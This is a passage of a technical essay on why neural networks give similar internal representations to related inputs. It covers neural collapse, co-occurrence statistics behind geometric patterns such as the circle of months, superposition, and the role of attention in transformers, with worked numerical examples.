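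This difference in length causes errors when data are scarce. With only five sentences per class, one vegetable position may contain mostly common words and another mostly rare words. The classifier then learns weights of different sizes for the two positions, even though both represent the same concept. With 500 sentences per class, each position has a similar mix of words, and even the network without LayerNorm reached 100% accuracy. LayerNorm removes the problem by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives every word vector the same length. So the representations of two words with exactly the same role can fail to converge because the words differ in frequency, and an ordinary design choice like LayerNorm can determine whether they converge.

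### Random labels

The clearest case of convergence without a shared feature comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) gave the name neural collapse to what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The last-layer states of all training images in a class converge towards their average, and the class averages spread out until the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. With ten classes, the cosine similarity between any two class averages, measured from the overall centre, approaches −1/9.

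Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed that the inputs needn't play any part in this. They left out all the layers before the last one and treated the last-layer state of each training example as a vector that training can set to any value. For classes with equal numbers of examples, and at least as many dimensions as classes, they proved that the loss is lowest only when

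h(k, i) = √(λ_W / (λ_H · n)) · w(k).

Here h(k, i) is the state of example i in class k, w(k) is the classifier's weight vector for that class, n is the number of examples per class, and λ_W and λ_H are the strengths of the penalties on large weights and large states. The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so every example in a class has the same state, whatever it depicts. They also proved that gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse local minimum when the states have more dimensions than there are classes.

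If two examples of one class had different states, replacing both states with their average would lower the training objective. The classification loss is a convex function of the state, so its total wouldn't increase. The penalty on large states would fall, because the squared length of the average of two different vectors is smaller than the average of their squared lengths. So examples with the same label must have the same state at the optimum.

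Since the argument doesn't depend on what the images show, it should also hold when the labels are meaningless. Zhu and colleagues report that neural collapse persists when they train large networks on random labels. In such a network, a photo of a frog and a photo of a truck can end up with nearly the same last-layer state just because both received label 3, which is unrelated to what either photo shows.

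The arrangement of the classes is further evidence for this. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) studied labels that are vectors with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, which are all perpendicular to each other. In their model, strengthening a penalty on the classifier's bias term makes the uncentred class averages of the hidden representations perpendicular too, so the representations take on the geometry of the labels.

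Classes can converge even when their labels differ. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained networks to match each image's vector to a vector for its label, but training could also change the label vectors. The loss is then zero if all images and labels have the same vector, even though such a network can't tell any classes apart. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, accuracy on the training images first rose and then declined as the label vectors moved closer together. In a simplified model, Yao and colleagues traced this to a small fraction of examples that the network can't classify consistently, which gradually pull the vectors of different classes together. This convergence comes from a flaw in the objective, and the merged classes needn't have anything in common.

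Language models don't meet the conditions for full neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several of these conditions, including equally large classes and noise-free labels. If we treat each possible next token as a class, some classes are much larger than others, and the same text can have several continuations. Zhu and colleagues' theorem also requires at least as many dimensions as classes, but Llama 3.1 8B has many more vocabulary tokens than hidden-state dimensions. Training still pulls together inputs with equal targets, but other pressures compete with this effect.

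### Inputs outside the training set

A network can memorise random labels for its training images, but it can't predict them for new images, because nothing in a new image indicates its random label. Convergence on held-out inputs, those not used in training, is therefore stronger evidence of a shared feature than convergence on training inputs. The network was not trained on labels for the held-out inputs, so if they end up near the training examples of the correct class more often than chance would allow, the network must have used something that the inputs have in common.

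*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes weak test collapse, in which every held-out input lands on one of the class points, from strong test collapse, in which it lands on the point for its correct class. A network could show weak test collapse and still assign held-out images to classes at random. Strong test collapse is too much to expect, because the paper's definition requires it to occur for training sets of any size. A network trained on ten images would already have to classify new ones as well as possible.

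Hui and colleagues trained several types of network on five image datasets until they made no errors on the training images. They measured collapse as the variance within classes divided by the variance between class averages, so 0 means complete collapse. This ratio became very small for the training images in many settings but not all. It didn't become negligible for held-out images in any setting.

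Held-out images still converged to some extent. As Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the ratio fell for held-out images. It rose for training images, because larger training sets had collapsed less by the time training stopped. Someone who looked only at the training images would have concluded that more data weakened convergence. Hui and colleagues caution that the fall on held-out images doesn't show that convergence improves accuracy, since a network that makes fewer errors must have less scattered states.

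Later theory suggests that the gap between training and held-out inputs depends on the data. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) analysed a three-layer network, taking its inputs into account. They proved that when the classes are well separated in the data, training can achieve both within-class collapse and a vanishing loss on new examples. The network can then generalise from differences between classes that are already present in the inputs.

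Strong convergence can also indicate that a network has lost features. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If its states collapse completely to two points, no classifier that uses those states can identify the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy, because it can only guess among the five kinds in each group. They trained networks to separate odd from even digits, or animals from vehicles, and then retrained them to recognise the individual categories. The more the states for training images had collapsed in the first stage, the lower the accuracy was after the second. A network with less similar states for cats and frogs may therefore encode more about what animals have in common, as well as how they differ.

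In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. This makes it harder to attribute convergence well before the output directly to the label, although the experiment used only one small network.

The parity network's performance on held-out inputs is good evidence of a shared feature. The network was given no labels for sequences longer than 10 bits, yet it handled sequences a thousand times longer, which it could do only by keeping track of parity. Convergence among held-out natural images or text is harder to interpret. It rules out memorised labels as the explanation, but the inputs may share something as shallow as a background colour or a set of words that often occur together.

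## Can shared input statistics alone explain the convergence?

The two Tolkien questions might have similar hidden representations simply because "Gandalf" and "Mount Doom" appear near similar words in ordinary text. A model that learned only which words appear near which others could give the two names similar vectors without any concept of Middle-earth.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes a strong case for this kind of explanation. Earlier studies found that probes on a language model's hidden states can predict where a place is, when a historical figure died, whether a sentence describes pain, and which emotion a story conveys. The paper repeats such tests with static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, and reproduces much of the evidence in all four cases.

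The language models did better on several tasks. But where the paper could examine this advantage, it came mostly from assigning historical figures to the right century and places to the right country. Richer word statistics could explain that too, because places in the same country share the vocabulary of its language and institutions. Some of the remaining advantage came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. When each Wikipedia entry had its own static vector, so that towns with the same name no longer shared one, these vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on place coordinates and Llama 2 7B on years of death.

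### From word counts to vectors

Let P_ij be the probability that a random pair of nearby words in a corpus consists of i and j, and let P_i be the probability of word i on its own. If two words have nothing to do with each other, P_ij equals P_i·P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix records how far each pair departs from this:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j)).

An entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. For pairs that aren't too far from chance, the entry is very close to log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j)), the pointwise mutual information. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg (2014) with connecting that quantity to word2vec, a method for learning word embeddings. It also extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction, treating concepts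 as principal components of the training data's statistics.

Word2vec pulls together the vectors of words that often occur together and pushes unrelated ones apart. This is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose dot products w_i·w_j match the entries M*_ij as closely as possible. The best choice comes from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector φ assigns one number to every word, such that

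Σⱼ M*_ij · φ(j) = λ · φ(i)

for every word i, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. With d dimensions, the embedding of word i is

(√|λ₁|·φ₁(i), √|λ₂|·φ₂(i), …, √|λ_d|·φ_d(i)),

which uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The eigenvector equation explains why words that appear near similar sets of words have similar vectors. Dividing both sides by λ shows that φ(i) is a weighted sum over the vocabulary, with weights from row i of the matrix. So if two words have the same row, they get the same number in every eigenvector whose eigenvalue isn't zero, and therefore the same embedding. Synonyms can have nearly identical rows even if writers rarely use them side by side, because nearly all the entries in those rows concern other words.

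### Why the months form a circle

The names of the months show how much structure these counts can produce. If we plot the vectors of the twelve months along the two directions in which they vary most, they form a circle in calendar order, with January between December and February. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found this circle both in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 2B and in simple word embeddings computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia.

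Their explanation is that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, occur together about as often as November and December. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. They replaced the co-occurrence value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same interval apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variation in the original values.

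We can derive a circle by hand with four seasons instead of twelve months. Suppose the entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for winter, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for spring, −1.6 for summer and 0 for autumn. This is 1.6 times the original list, so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. The same calculation shows that (0, 1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors don't contribute to the shape, because (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every season the same value and (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.

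Once we scale the first two eigenvectors to length 1 and multiply them by √1.6, winter is at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). These are equally spaced points on a circle, in calendar order, although the matrix contains only how often the words occur together.

The argument works for any number n of equally spaced words. Write C(d) for the entry of two words d steps apart, and try the wave cos(θt) as an eigenvector, where t is a word's position and θ = 2πk/n for a whole number k. The words d steps before and after position t together contribute

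C(d)·[cos(θ(t − d)) + cos(θ(t + d))] = 2·C(d)·cos(θd)·cos(θt).

The factor in front of cos(θt) is the same at every position, so multiplying by the matrix only rescales the wave. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and plotting the two waves against each other traces a circle. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave (k = 1, one cycle a year) has the largest eigenvalue, which is why the circle dominates the plot. The next pair of waves completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle. In Storan and colleagues' corpus, the months' positions in these first four dimensions matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

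Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, and Karkada and colleagues found one. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, probably because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences with other years depend on more than the time between them. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompts for 1735, 1835 and 1935 also had similar hidden states. The model splits numbers into single digits, so this similarity comes from the digits these years share, not from history.

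### Does the circle depend on months appearing together?

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle disappears if the months never occur together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix instead of the text. They set P_ij to P_i·P_j for every pair of months, which makes all 144 month–month entries zero, as if the months occurred independently of each other.

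The matrix covered the 25,000 most frequent words, and the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when choosing the directions to plot, because it is also a common verb.) The dot products between the months' vectors also came close to the original co-occurrences, which were no longer in the matrix.

In theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words can reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the 144 zeros, and the circle is then lost. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions can reproduce only the strongest patterns across the whole vocabulary.

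Season is one of these patterns. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". In the eigenvector equation, the value for December is a weighted sum over all 25,000 words, and the edit removes only twelve terms. The remaining terms still place December near the winter words and August near the summer words.

Karkada and colleagues checked this by building much smaller matrices from the twelve months and a few helper words, again with the month–month entries set to zero. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This comparison favored the seasonal words, because Karkada and colleagues selected them by how strongly their embeddings already depended on the months. But adding more words chosen at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly,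 so the seasonal information seems to be spread widely across the vocabulary.

Their model of this has a latent variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a peak season t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words have no connection apart from the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·(1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

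where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)·g(u + Δ) over the year. The co-occurrence of two words then depends only on the interval between their peaks. This is the condition that produced the circle, and here it follows from the latent variable.

The model also explains the circle's robustness, because the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words. Suppose there are 1,000 such words, with peaks spread evenly over the year, and the matrix entry for two words whose peaks are Δ years apart is 0.2·cos(2πΔ). The yearly wave then has an eigenvalue of 1,000 × 0.2 / 2 = 100. The block for the twelve months alone has an eigenvalue of 12 × 0.2 / 2 = 1.2, so deleting that block barely changes the wave.

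An older result suggests that the effect isn't limited to seasons. Word embeddings can complete analogies such as king − man + woman = queen. In a 2020 experiment cited by Karkada and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the embeddings still completed the analogies.

### Chords and stars

The embeddings form a circle when shifting every word by the same interval leaves the statistics unchanged. Storan and colleagues proved that, more generally, if a group of transformations, such as rotations or reflections, leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the group determines which shapes the embeddings can take. The corpus then determines which of these shapes are most prominent.

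They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The theory considers two transformations: transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion, which mirrors the chords and swaps major with minor. If the statistics were perfectly symmetric under both, the matrix would have 19 distinct entries instead of 300. Averaging the entries that symmetry would make equal preserved 82% of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords preserved nearly as much. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, both ordered by the circle of fifths. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

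The third case is a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that large language models arrange stars and constellations roughly as they appear in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the states of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. In the best-matching three dimensions, the objects' positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with their true positions. Embeddings computed from four old astronomy books reached 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects.

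The books are weaker evidence than the chorales. Storan and colleagues started with 24 books and kept the four whose word statistics correlated with positions in the sky. They found essentially no such correlation in the 17-million-word Wikipedia corpus, which is about 130 times as large as the four books combined. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would produce a sphere as sharp as the model's, so stargazing guides in the training data could be responsible. But their theorems cover word embeddings, and they had no co-occurrence counts for the language model. They used the similarities between its hidden states instead, which can show that the states have the predicted symmetry but not that word counts caused it.

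### When a latent variable produces the statistics

In the seasonal model, the time of year shapes the word counts, and the word counts shape the embeddings. The circle therefore comes from word statistics and also reflects a latent variable. Finding that co-occurrence counts predict the geometry doesn't rule out a shared latent feature, because that feature may have produced the counts.

We can still ask whether the network infers the latent variable for each text. Static embeddings don't, because they give "Christmas" the same vector, close to those of winter words, in every text, including a story about Christmas on a beach in Sydney. If a network's hidden states for that story resembled its states for other summer stories despite the wintry vocabulary, fixed word vectors couldn't explain the resemblance.

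When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months on their own, "May" was out of place on the circle at every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded as the vectors passed through the layers. The model evidently uses context to distinguish the month from the verb. Fixed word vectors can't do this, but it is much simpler than inferring the season of a story.

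Longer phrases have statistics too, but including them makes the statistical explanation much harder to test, because a model trained to predict text can learn only the statistics of that text. The claim that pairwise co-occurrence explains a particular case of convergence is more useful, since we can compute the counts and check whether they predict it.

Van Rossem and Saxe's parity task is a cleaner test because the bits were independent of each other. Their co-occurrences therefore can't explain why the hidden representations of sequences with equal parity merged.

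Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give an example with more visible geometry. They trained a small network on pairs of large US cities to answer in which of eight compass directions one city lies from the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were especially likely to occur together. Nevertheless, a linear probe fitted to the network's embeddings of some cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98.

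The network also relied on this map. Its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinates in the embeddings, but to 22% when they removed just the coordinates. They found the same pattern in a network trained to add numbers modulo 113, whose embeddings form circles.

In these cases, the training targets supply the information that would otherwise come from co-occurrence. The answer "north-west" depends on where both cities are, and storing coordinates is an efficient way to produce it. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together in the data. If it does, co-occurrence may be the cause. If the features are uncorrelated, the network has probably learned the underlying quantity because the task requires it. In ordinary text, cities that are close together also tend to appear together, so a match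 doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

### Unrelated inputs in the same units

The month circle survived partly because 1,000 dimensions are too few to give each of 25,000 words its own direction. A shortage of dimensions can also make inputs share parts of a representation when they have nothing in common. This happens in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

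For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features. It could use the direction (0.8, 0.6) for French text, (0.8, −0.6) for chess and (−1, 0) for recipes. The first neuron then has an activation of 0.8 for both a French poem and a chess problem. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to seemingly unrelated things. If we looked only at this neuron, the poem and the chess problem would seem to match, although the cosine similarity of their full vectors is just 0.28. This is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that don't line up with single neurons.

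Overlap also causes interference. A network that detects chess by taking the dot product with (0.8, −0.6) gets 1 for the chess problem, but also 0.28 for the French poem. It can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.3 and then applying ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the usual account of superposition, developed by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, interference is noise of this kind, and a network should arrange its features to keep it small.

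Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can be useful if features are correlated. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. The network's estimate that word i was present is

ReLU(‖w_i‖²·f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i),

where f_i is 1 if the word is in the passage and 0 otherwise, w_i is the word's direction in the compressed layer, and b_i is an adjustable offset. The sum over the other words is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", and it is usually right to do so.

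When the input contained only "Christmas", the network's estimate for the word was 0.2, far below the correct value of 1. Adding related words brought the estimate much closer to 1. The network relied even more on other words for "Beatles", which it could hardly detect alone. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the estimate.

This makes a network with few dimensions more likely to place related words together. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the directions formed clear clusters, such as sports terms and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added a weight-decay penalty, because shared directions need smaller weights than separate ones. The months formed a circle in these networks too. As the layer grew, the months' directions became almost perpendicular to one another and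 the circle disappeared, but the Roman numerals stayed in order. Two networks trained on the same passages can therefore differ in whether related words converge because one has more dimensions.

### Meaningful clusters of poorly encoded words

Words can form a sensible cluster even if the network does not encode each of them well. Prieto and colleagues tested this by scoring how well the autoencoder rebuilt each word, where an R² of 0 means no better than guessing the word's average frequency. Words with an R² below 0.3 still fell into meaningful clusters. In the network with 200 dimensions, the science words even divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network rebuilt many of them only partially.

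Their explanation is that the network represents an uncommon word mainly through directions it shares with related words. The network places a rare astronomical term near other astronomy words because they appear in the same passages. One can tell from the compressed vector that the passage was probably about astronomy, but not reliably whether it contained that term.

Prieto and colleagues displayed the clusters with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can make groups look more separate than they are. The autoencoders are also much simpler than language models, and their only task was to record which words were present. A two-layer transformer produced similar clusters and a circle of months, but its task was nearly the same: to list the words that had appeared so far.

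Even so, the result limits what we can infer from the Tolkien example. If the state for the Mount Doom question lies among states for other questions about Middle-earth, the network has encoded something about which words tend to appear with those in the question, but not necessarily which place the question is about.

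## What does attention contribute to convergence?

In the two Tolkien questions, only attention can carry information about "Gandalf" or "Mount Doom" to the final question mark. An attention head could copy a component that the two names' vectors already share, or it could combine evidence from several words into something that none of them expresses alone. The two are hard to tell apart because attention does both by adding up weighted vectors.

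### One attention head, step by step

At every position i, the head multiplies the residual-stream vector xᵢ by learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To update position i, it compares the query there with the key at each position j up to and including i. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √m),

where m is the number of entries in a query and the sum runs over all positions l up to i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the head adds the weighted values to the residual stream:

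xᵢ → xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·vⱼ.

The queries and keys control which positions an attention head reads from, and the values control what it copies. A layer has many heads, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs together.

Consider three prompts of two tokens each: "Gandalf?", "Mordor?" and "Butter?". Suppose the embeddings are

- Gandalf: (2, 1, 0)
- Mordor: (2, −1, 0)
- Butter: (0, 1, 0)
- the question mark: (0, 0, 1)

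The first coordinate represents a feature the Tolkien names share, perhaps because they occur near the same words. The second helps tell names apart. In this example, the head uses the third coordinate as its query and the first as its key. Its value keeps the first coordinate and sets the others to zero.

In "Gandalf?", the question mark has a query of 1, and the keys are 2 for "Gandalf" and 0 for the question mark, so the weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 to the first coordinate, and the final state is (1.76, 0, 1). "Mordor?" gives the same result. In "Butter?", the head has nothing to copy, so the state stays at (0, 0, 1).

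The two Tolkien prompts now have a cosine similarity of 1, although the similarity between the names themselves is only 0.6. The head hasn't worked out that both prompts concern Middle-earth. It has copied one coordinate and left behind the one in which the names differ. (Exact agreement requires hand-picked weights like these. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, a trained transformer would almost surely keep some trace of the difference.)

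The states of all three prompts were identical before attention. The head moved both Tolkien prompts away from "Butter?" in the same direction, which lowered their similarity to that prompt from 1 to 0.49, but it did not bring them closer to each other. When prompts share their last token, convergence at that position means that attention has added similar vectors to the same starting vector.

### Averaging the raw embeddings

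A simple control is therefore to average each prompt's token embeddings from before the first layer and run the same similarity or clustering analysis on the averages. In the example, the related pair is already closer without any attention. The averages for "Gandalf?" and "Mordor?" have a cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for "Gandalf?" and "Butter?".

If averaged embeddings produce the same clusters as the states at layer 24, then mixing word vectors is enough to explain the clusters. The network may still have done something more sophisticated, but the clusters aren't evidence of it. Clusters that the averages don't reproduce need an explanation beyond plain averaging, but they don't prove that the network inferred anything. An attention head that puts most of its weight on "Gandalf" and little on "who is the" will produce sharper clusters than a plain average just by copying.

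A stronger baseline would therefore include the network's average attention patterns. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) built one by averaging, over a corpus, each head's attention from one vocabulary item to another. It then passed the input embeddings through the model's layers, using these fixed averages in place of the attention weights that a particular text would produce. This reproduced how each token's average vector changes from layer to layer in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and did so better than a version based on word co-occurrence.

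Early in training, the fixed averages seem to account for nearly everything the heads do. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing the heads with their averages did not change the loss on real text at first. The replacement began to change the loss around the time the models learned to copy patterns from earlier in the same text.

The corpus-wide averages can't settle the Tolkien case, because they predict only one average state for all question marks. But Adler and colleagues also have a version that accounts for a single context. The gap between this version's prediction and what a head actually adds in that context measures how far the head departs from its usual behavior, either because it attends to different places than usual or because the vectors it reads have unusual contents. If two prompts converged only because of that gap, word vectors and routine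 mixing would not be enough to explain the convergence.

### Copying can draw a map

Copying from context can also give representations a geometry that looks like understanding. In 2025, Park and colleagues gave language models random walks on a graph whose nodes were tokens. The models' hidden representations came to reflect the connections between the nodes, even though the graph existed only in the prompt. One interpretation is that the models first reorganise their representations into a map of the graph, then use it to choose valid next steps.

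*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a combination of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the graph, so this prediction is always a valid step, and the model doesn't need a map of the graph. The work's conference abstract reports that disabling the heads in these circuits made the models substantially worse at the task.

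It is easy to see how copying could produce the geometry as well. An induction circuit begins with a head that copies information about each token's predecessor into the token's own position. Suppose the graph is a ring of four words (apple, clock, river, shoe) whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so that all similarities start at 0. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is "clock" half the time and "shoe" the other half. If the head adds the predecessor's vector in full, the average state for "apple" becomes

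apple + ½·clock + ½·shoe.

The same calculation for the other three gives a cosine similarity of 0.67 between neighbours and 0.33 between opposite words. One round of copying has made the ring visible in the hidden states.

### Belief updating as a weighted sum

Attention can do more than copy. The clearest demonstration uses sources whose belief states we can calculate. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3, the source with three states and three tokens.

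Bayes' rule presents a problem for attention because it works one token at a time, and the effect of each token depends on the belief formed from all the tokens before it. A head in the first layer reads every earlier position at once, and the value at each position depends only on the token there (and on its place in the sequence). So the head can add up the evidence from separate tokens, but it can't adjust one token's contribution in light of the others. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what the best belief of this restricted form would be, and arrived at

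belief at d = π + Σₛ [P(state at d | token s) − π],

where π is the belief before seeing any tokens and the sum runs over positions 1 to d. Each token makes its own correction to π.

We can compare this sum with the full Bayesian calculation. Call the states A, B and C, and the tokens that favour them a, b and c. In one version used for training, seeing an "a" raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. Because the source sometimes changes state, the correction is multiplied by 0.55 with every further token. After "aa", the sum gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747 for state A, close to the Bayesian answer of 0.735. After a long run of "a"s, however, the sum approaches 0.93 while the Bayesian answer approaches 0.82. The sum is too high because each new "a" adds the full 0.267, even when earlier ones have already made state A likely.

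The theory predicts that attention weights shrink by the same factor of 0.55 with each step back, whatever the tokens are. It also predicts that the values for the three tokens point to the corners of a triangle, and that the states after attention form a specific fractal that differs from the true belief fractal. The trained network matched these predictions closely. The MLP then stretched and compressed the fractal until it resembled the true one.

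At the first two positions, however, the embeddings lay along the predicted line but pointed in the opposite direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. The predicted fractal was also less accurate when the tokens were much more or much less informative about the states than in this example.

If a source changes state so often that the correction factor is negative, an "a" is evidence for state A at one step and against it at the next. Softmax weights can't be negative, so a further prediction is that one head can't represent this alternation. Single-head transformers did get the geometry wrong in this case, and a second head, whose values pointed in the opposite direction, fixed it.

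This is mechanically the same weighted sum as in the "Gandalf?" example. I would still call it inference, because the weights and values match how evidence about a hidden state should add up and go out of date. Plain averaging gives "ab" and "ba" the same embedding, but the weighted sum gives state B a probability of 0.53 after "ab" and 0.35 after "ba". A network does more than pool its input if it separates such pairs correctly and brings together sequences that have different tokens but lead to similar beliefs.

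These networks were very small, though, with 64-dimensional states, and their attention depended almost entirely on distance. Heads in language models often attend based on content, and it's unclear how far the theory extends to them.

### What happens under repeated attention?

So far each token has gone through a single round of attention. Geshkovski and colleagues developed a theory of what happens over many rounds, which Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews and extends. The theory treats the tokens of a prompt as particles on a sphere and depth as time. In its basic form, token i moves according to

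dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ[ Σⱼ exp(β·xᵢ·xⱼ)·xⱼ / Σₖ exp(β·xᵢ·xₖ) ].

The expression in brackets is an attention-weighted average of all the tokens. Pᵢ removes the part of the movement that would change the length of xᵢ, and β controls how strongly the attention weights concentrate on similar tokens. So each token moves towards the others, and mostly towards those it already resembles.

In three or more dimensions, and for any β of zero or more, the tokens end up at a single point from almost every starting arrangement. The proof uses an energy that always increases as the tokens move, until they reach a stationary arrangement. Every stationary arrangement except full collapse is unstable, meaning that some small push leads away from it, and the starting arrangements that end at an unstable one have measure zero.

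Collapse can take a very long time. Under the equation, the cosine similarity of two perpendicular tokens initially increases at a rate of 2/(e^β + 1), which is 1 for β = 0, 0.013 for β = 5 and 0.00009 for β = 10. If the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group first contracts into a cluster in a time proportional to β. The clusters then last for a time that grows exponentially with β before they merge in sudden steps. A model with a few dozen layers could easily stop while several clusters remain.

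Rigollet shows something like this in the language model ALBERT XLarge v2, where the inner products between a text's tokens become concentrated near 1 between the input and layer 48. ALBERT matches the theory unusually well because it reuses the same weights in every layer. The basic equation also assumes that there is a single attention head and no MLPs, that the queries, keys and values all equal the token vectors, and that every token can attend to every other.

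Several of these assumptions affect the result, including where the model rescales tokens. If it rescales them after attention, the remaining gap between them shrinks like e^(−2t), but if it rescales them before attention, as GPT and Llama models do, the gap shrinks only like 1/t². *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the limit of infinitely many tokens, the tokens collapse rapidly when β is small enough, but it also gives an arrangement at β = 100 that never collapses to one point.

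With some weight matrices, attention can even move tokens apart instead of together. In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) allowed more general matrices and left out the rescaling. The direction of movement depends on A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹, where W combines the query and key matrices and V is the value matrix. If A is symmetric, tokens never move apart when it is negative definite and never move closer together when it is positive definite, as measured by a distance that depends on A. In language models they trained, weights that made tokens shrink towards zero hurt performance. When they removed GPT-2's rescaling steps and MLPs, its tokens moved outwards. Training may therefore favour weights that prevent attention from pulling tokens together.

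### Collapse within a prompt is not agreement between prompts

The particles in these theorems are the tokens of one prompt. In the basic model, the tokens of the Gandalf question would eventually gather at one point and those of the Mount Doom question at another. The theorem doesn't imply that these two points are close, so it can't explain why the two questions have similar states.

In theory, attention can make tokens from separate prompts converge even when the prompts have no concepts in common. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in a chatbot. It proves that under some conditions on the value matrix, including a positive largest eigenvalue, every token converges to one of two opposite points, ξ and −ξ. Here ξ is the eigenvector for the largest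 eigenvalue, so it depends on the model's weights and not on the text. Tokens from a question about Mount Doom and one about tax law would have the same two possible end points, so any similarity that arose this way would not be evidence that the questions share a concept.

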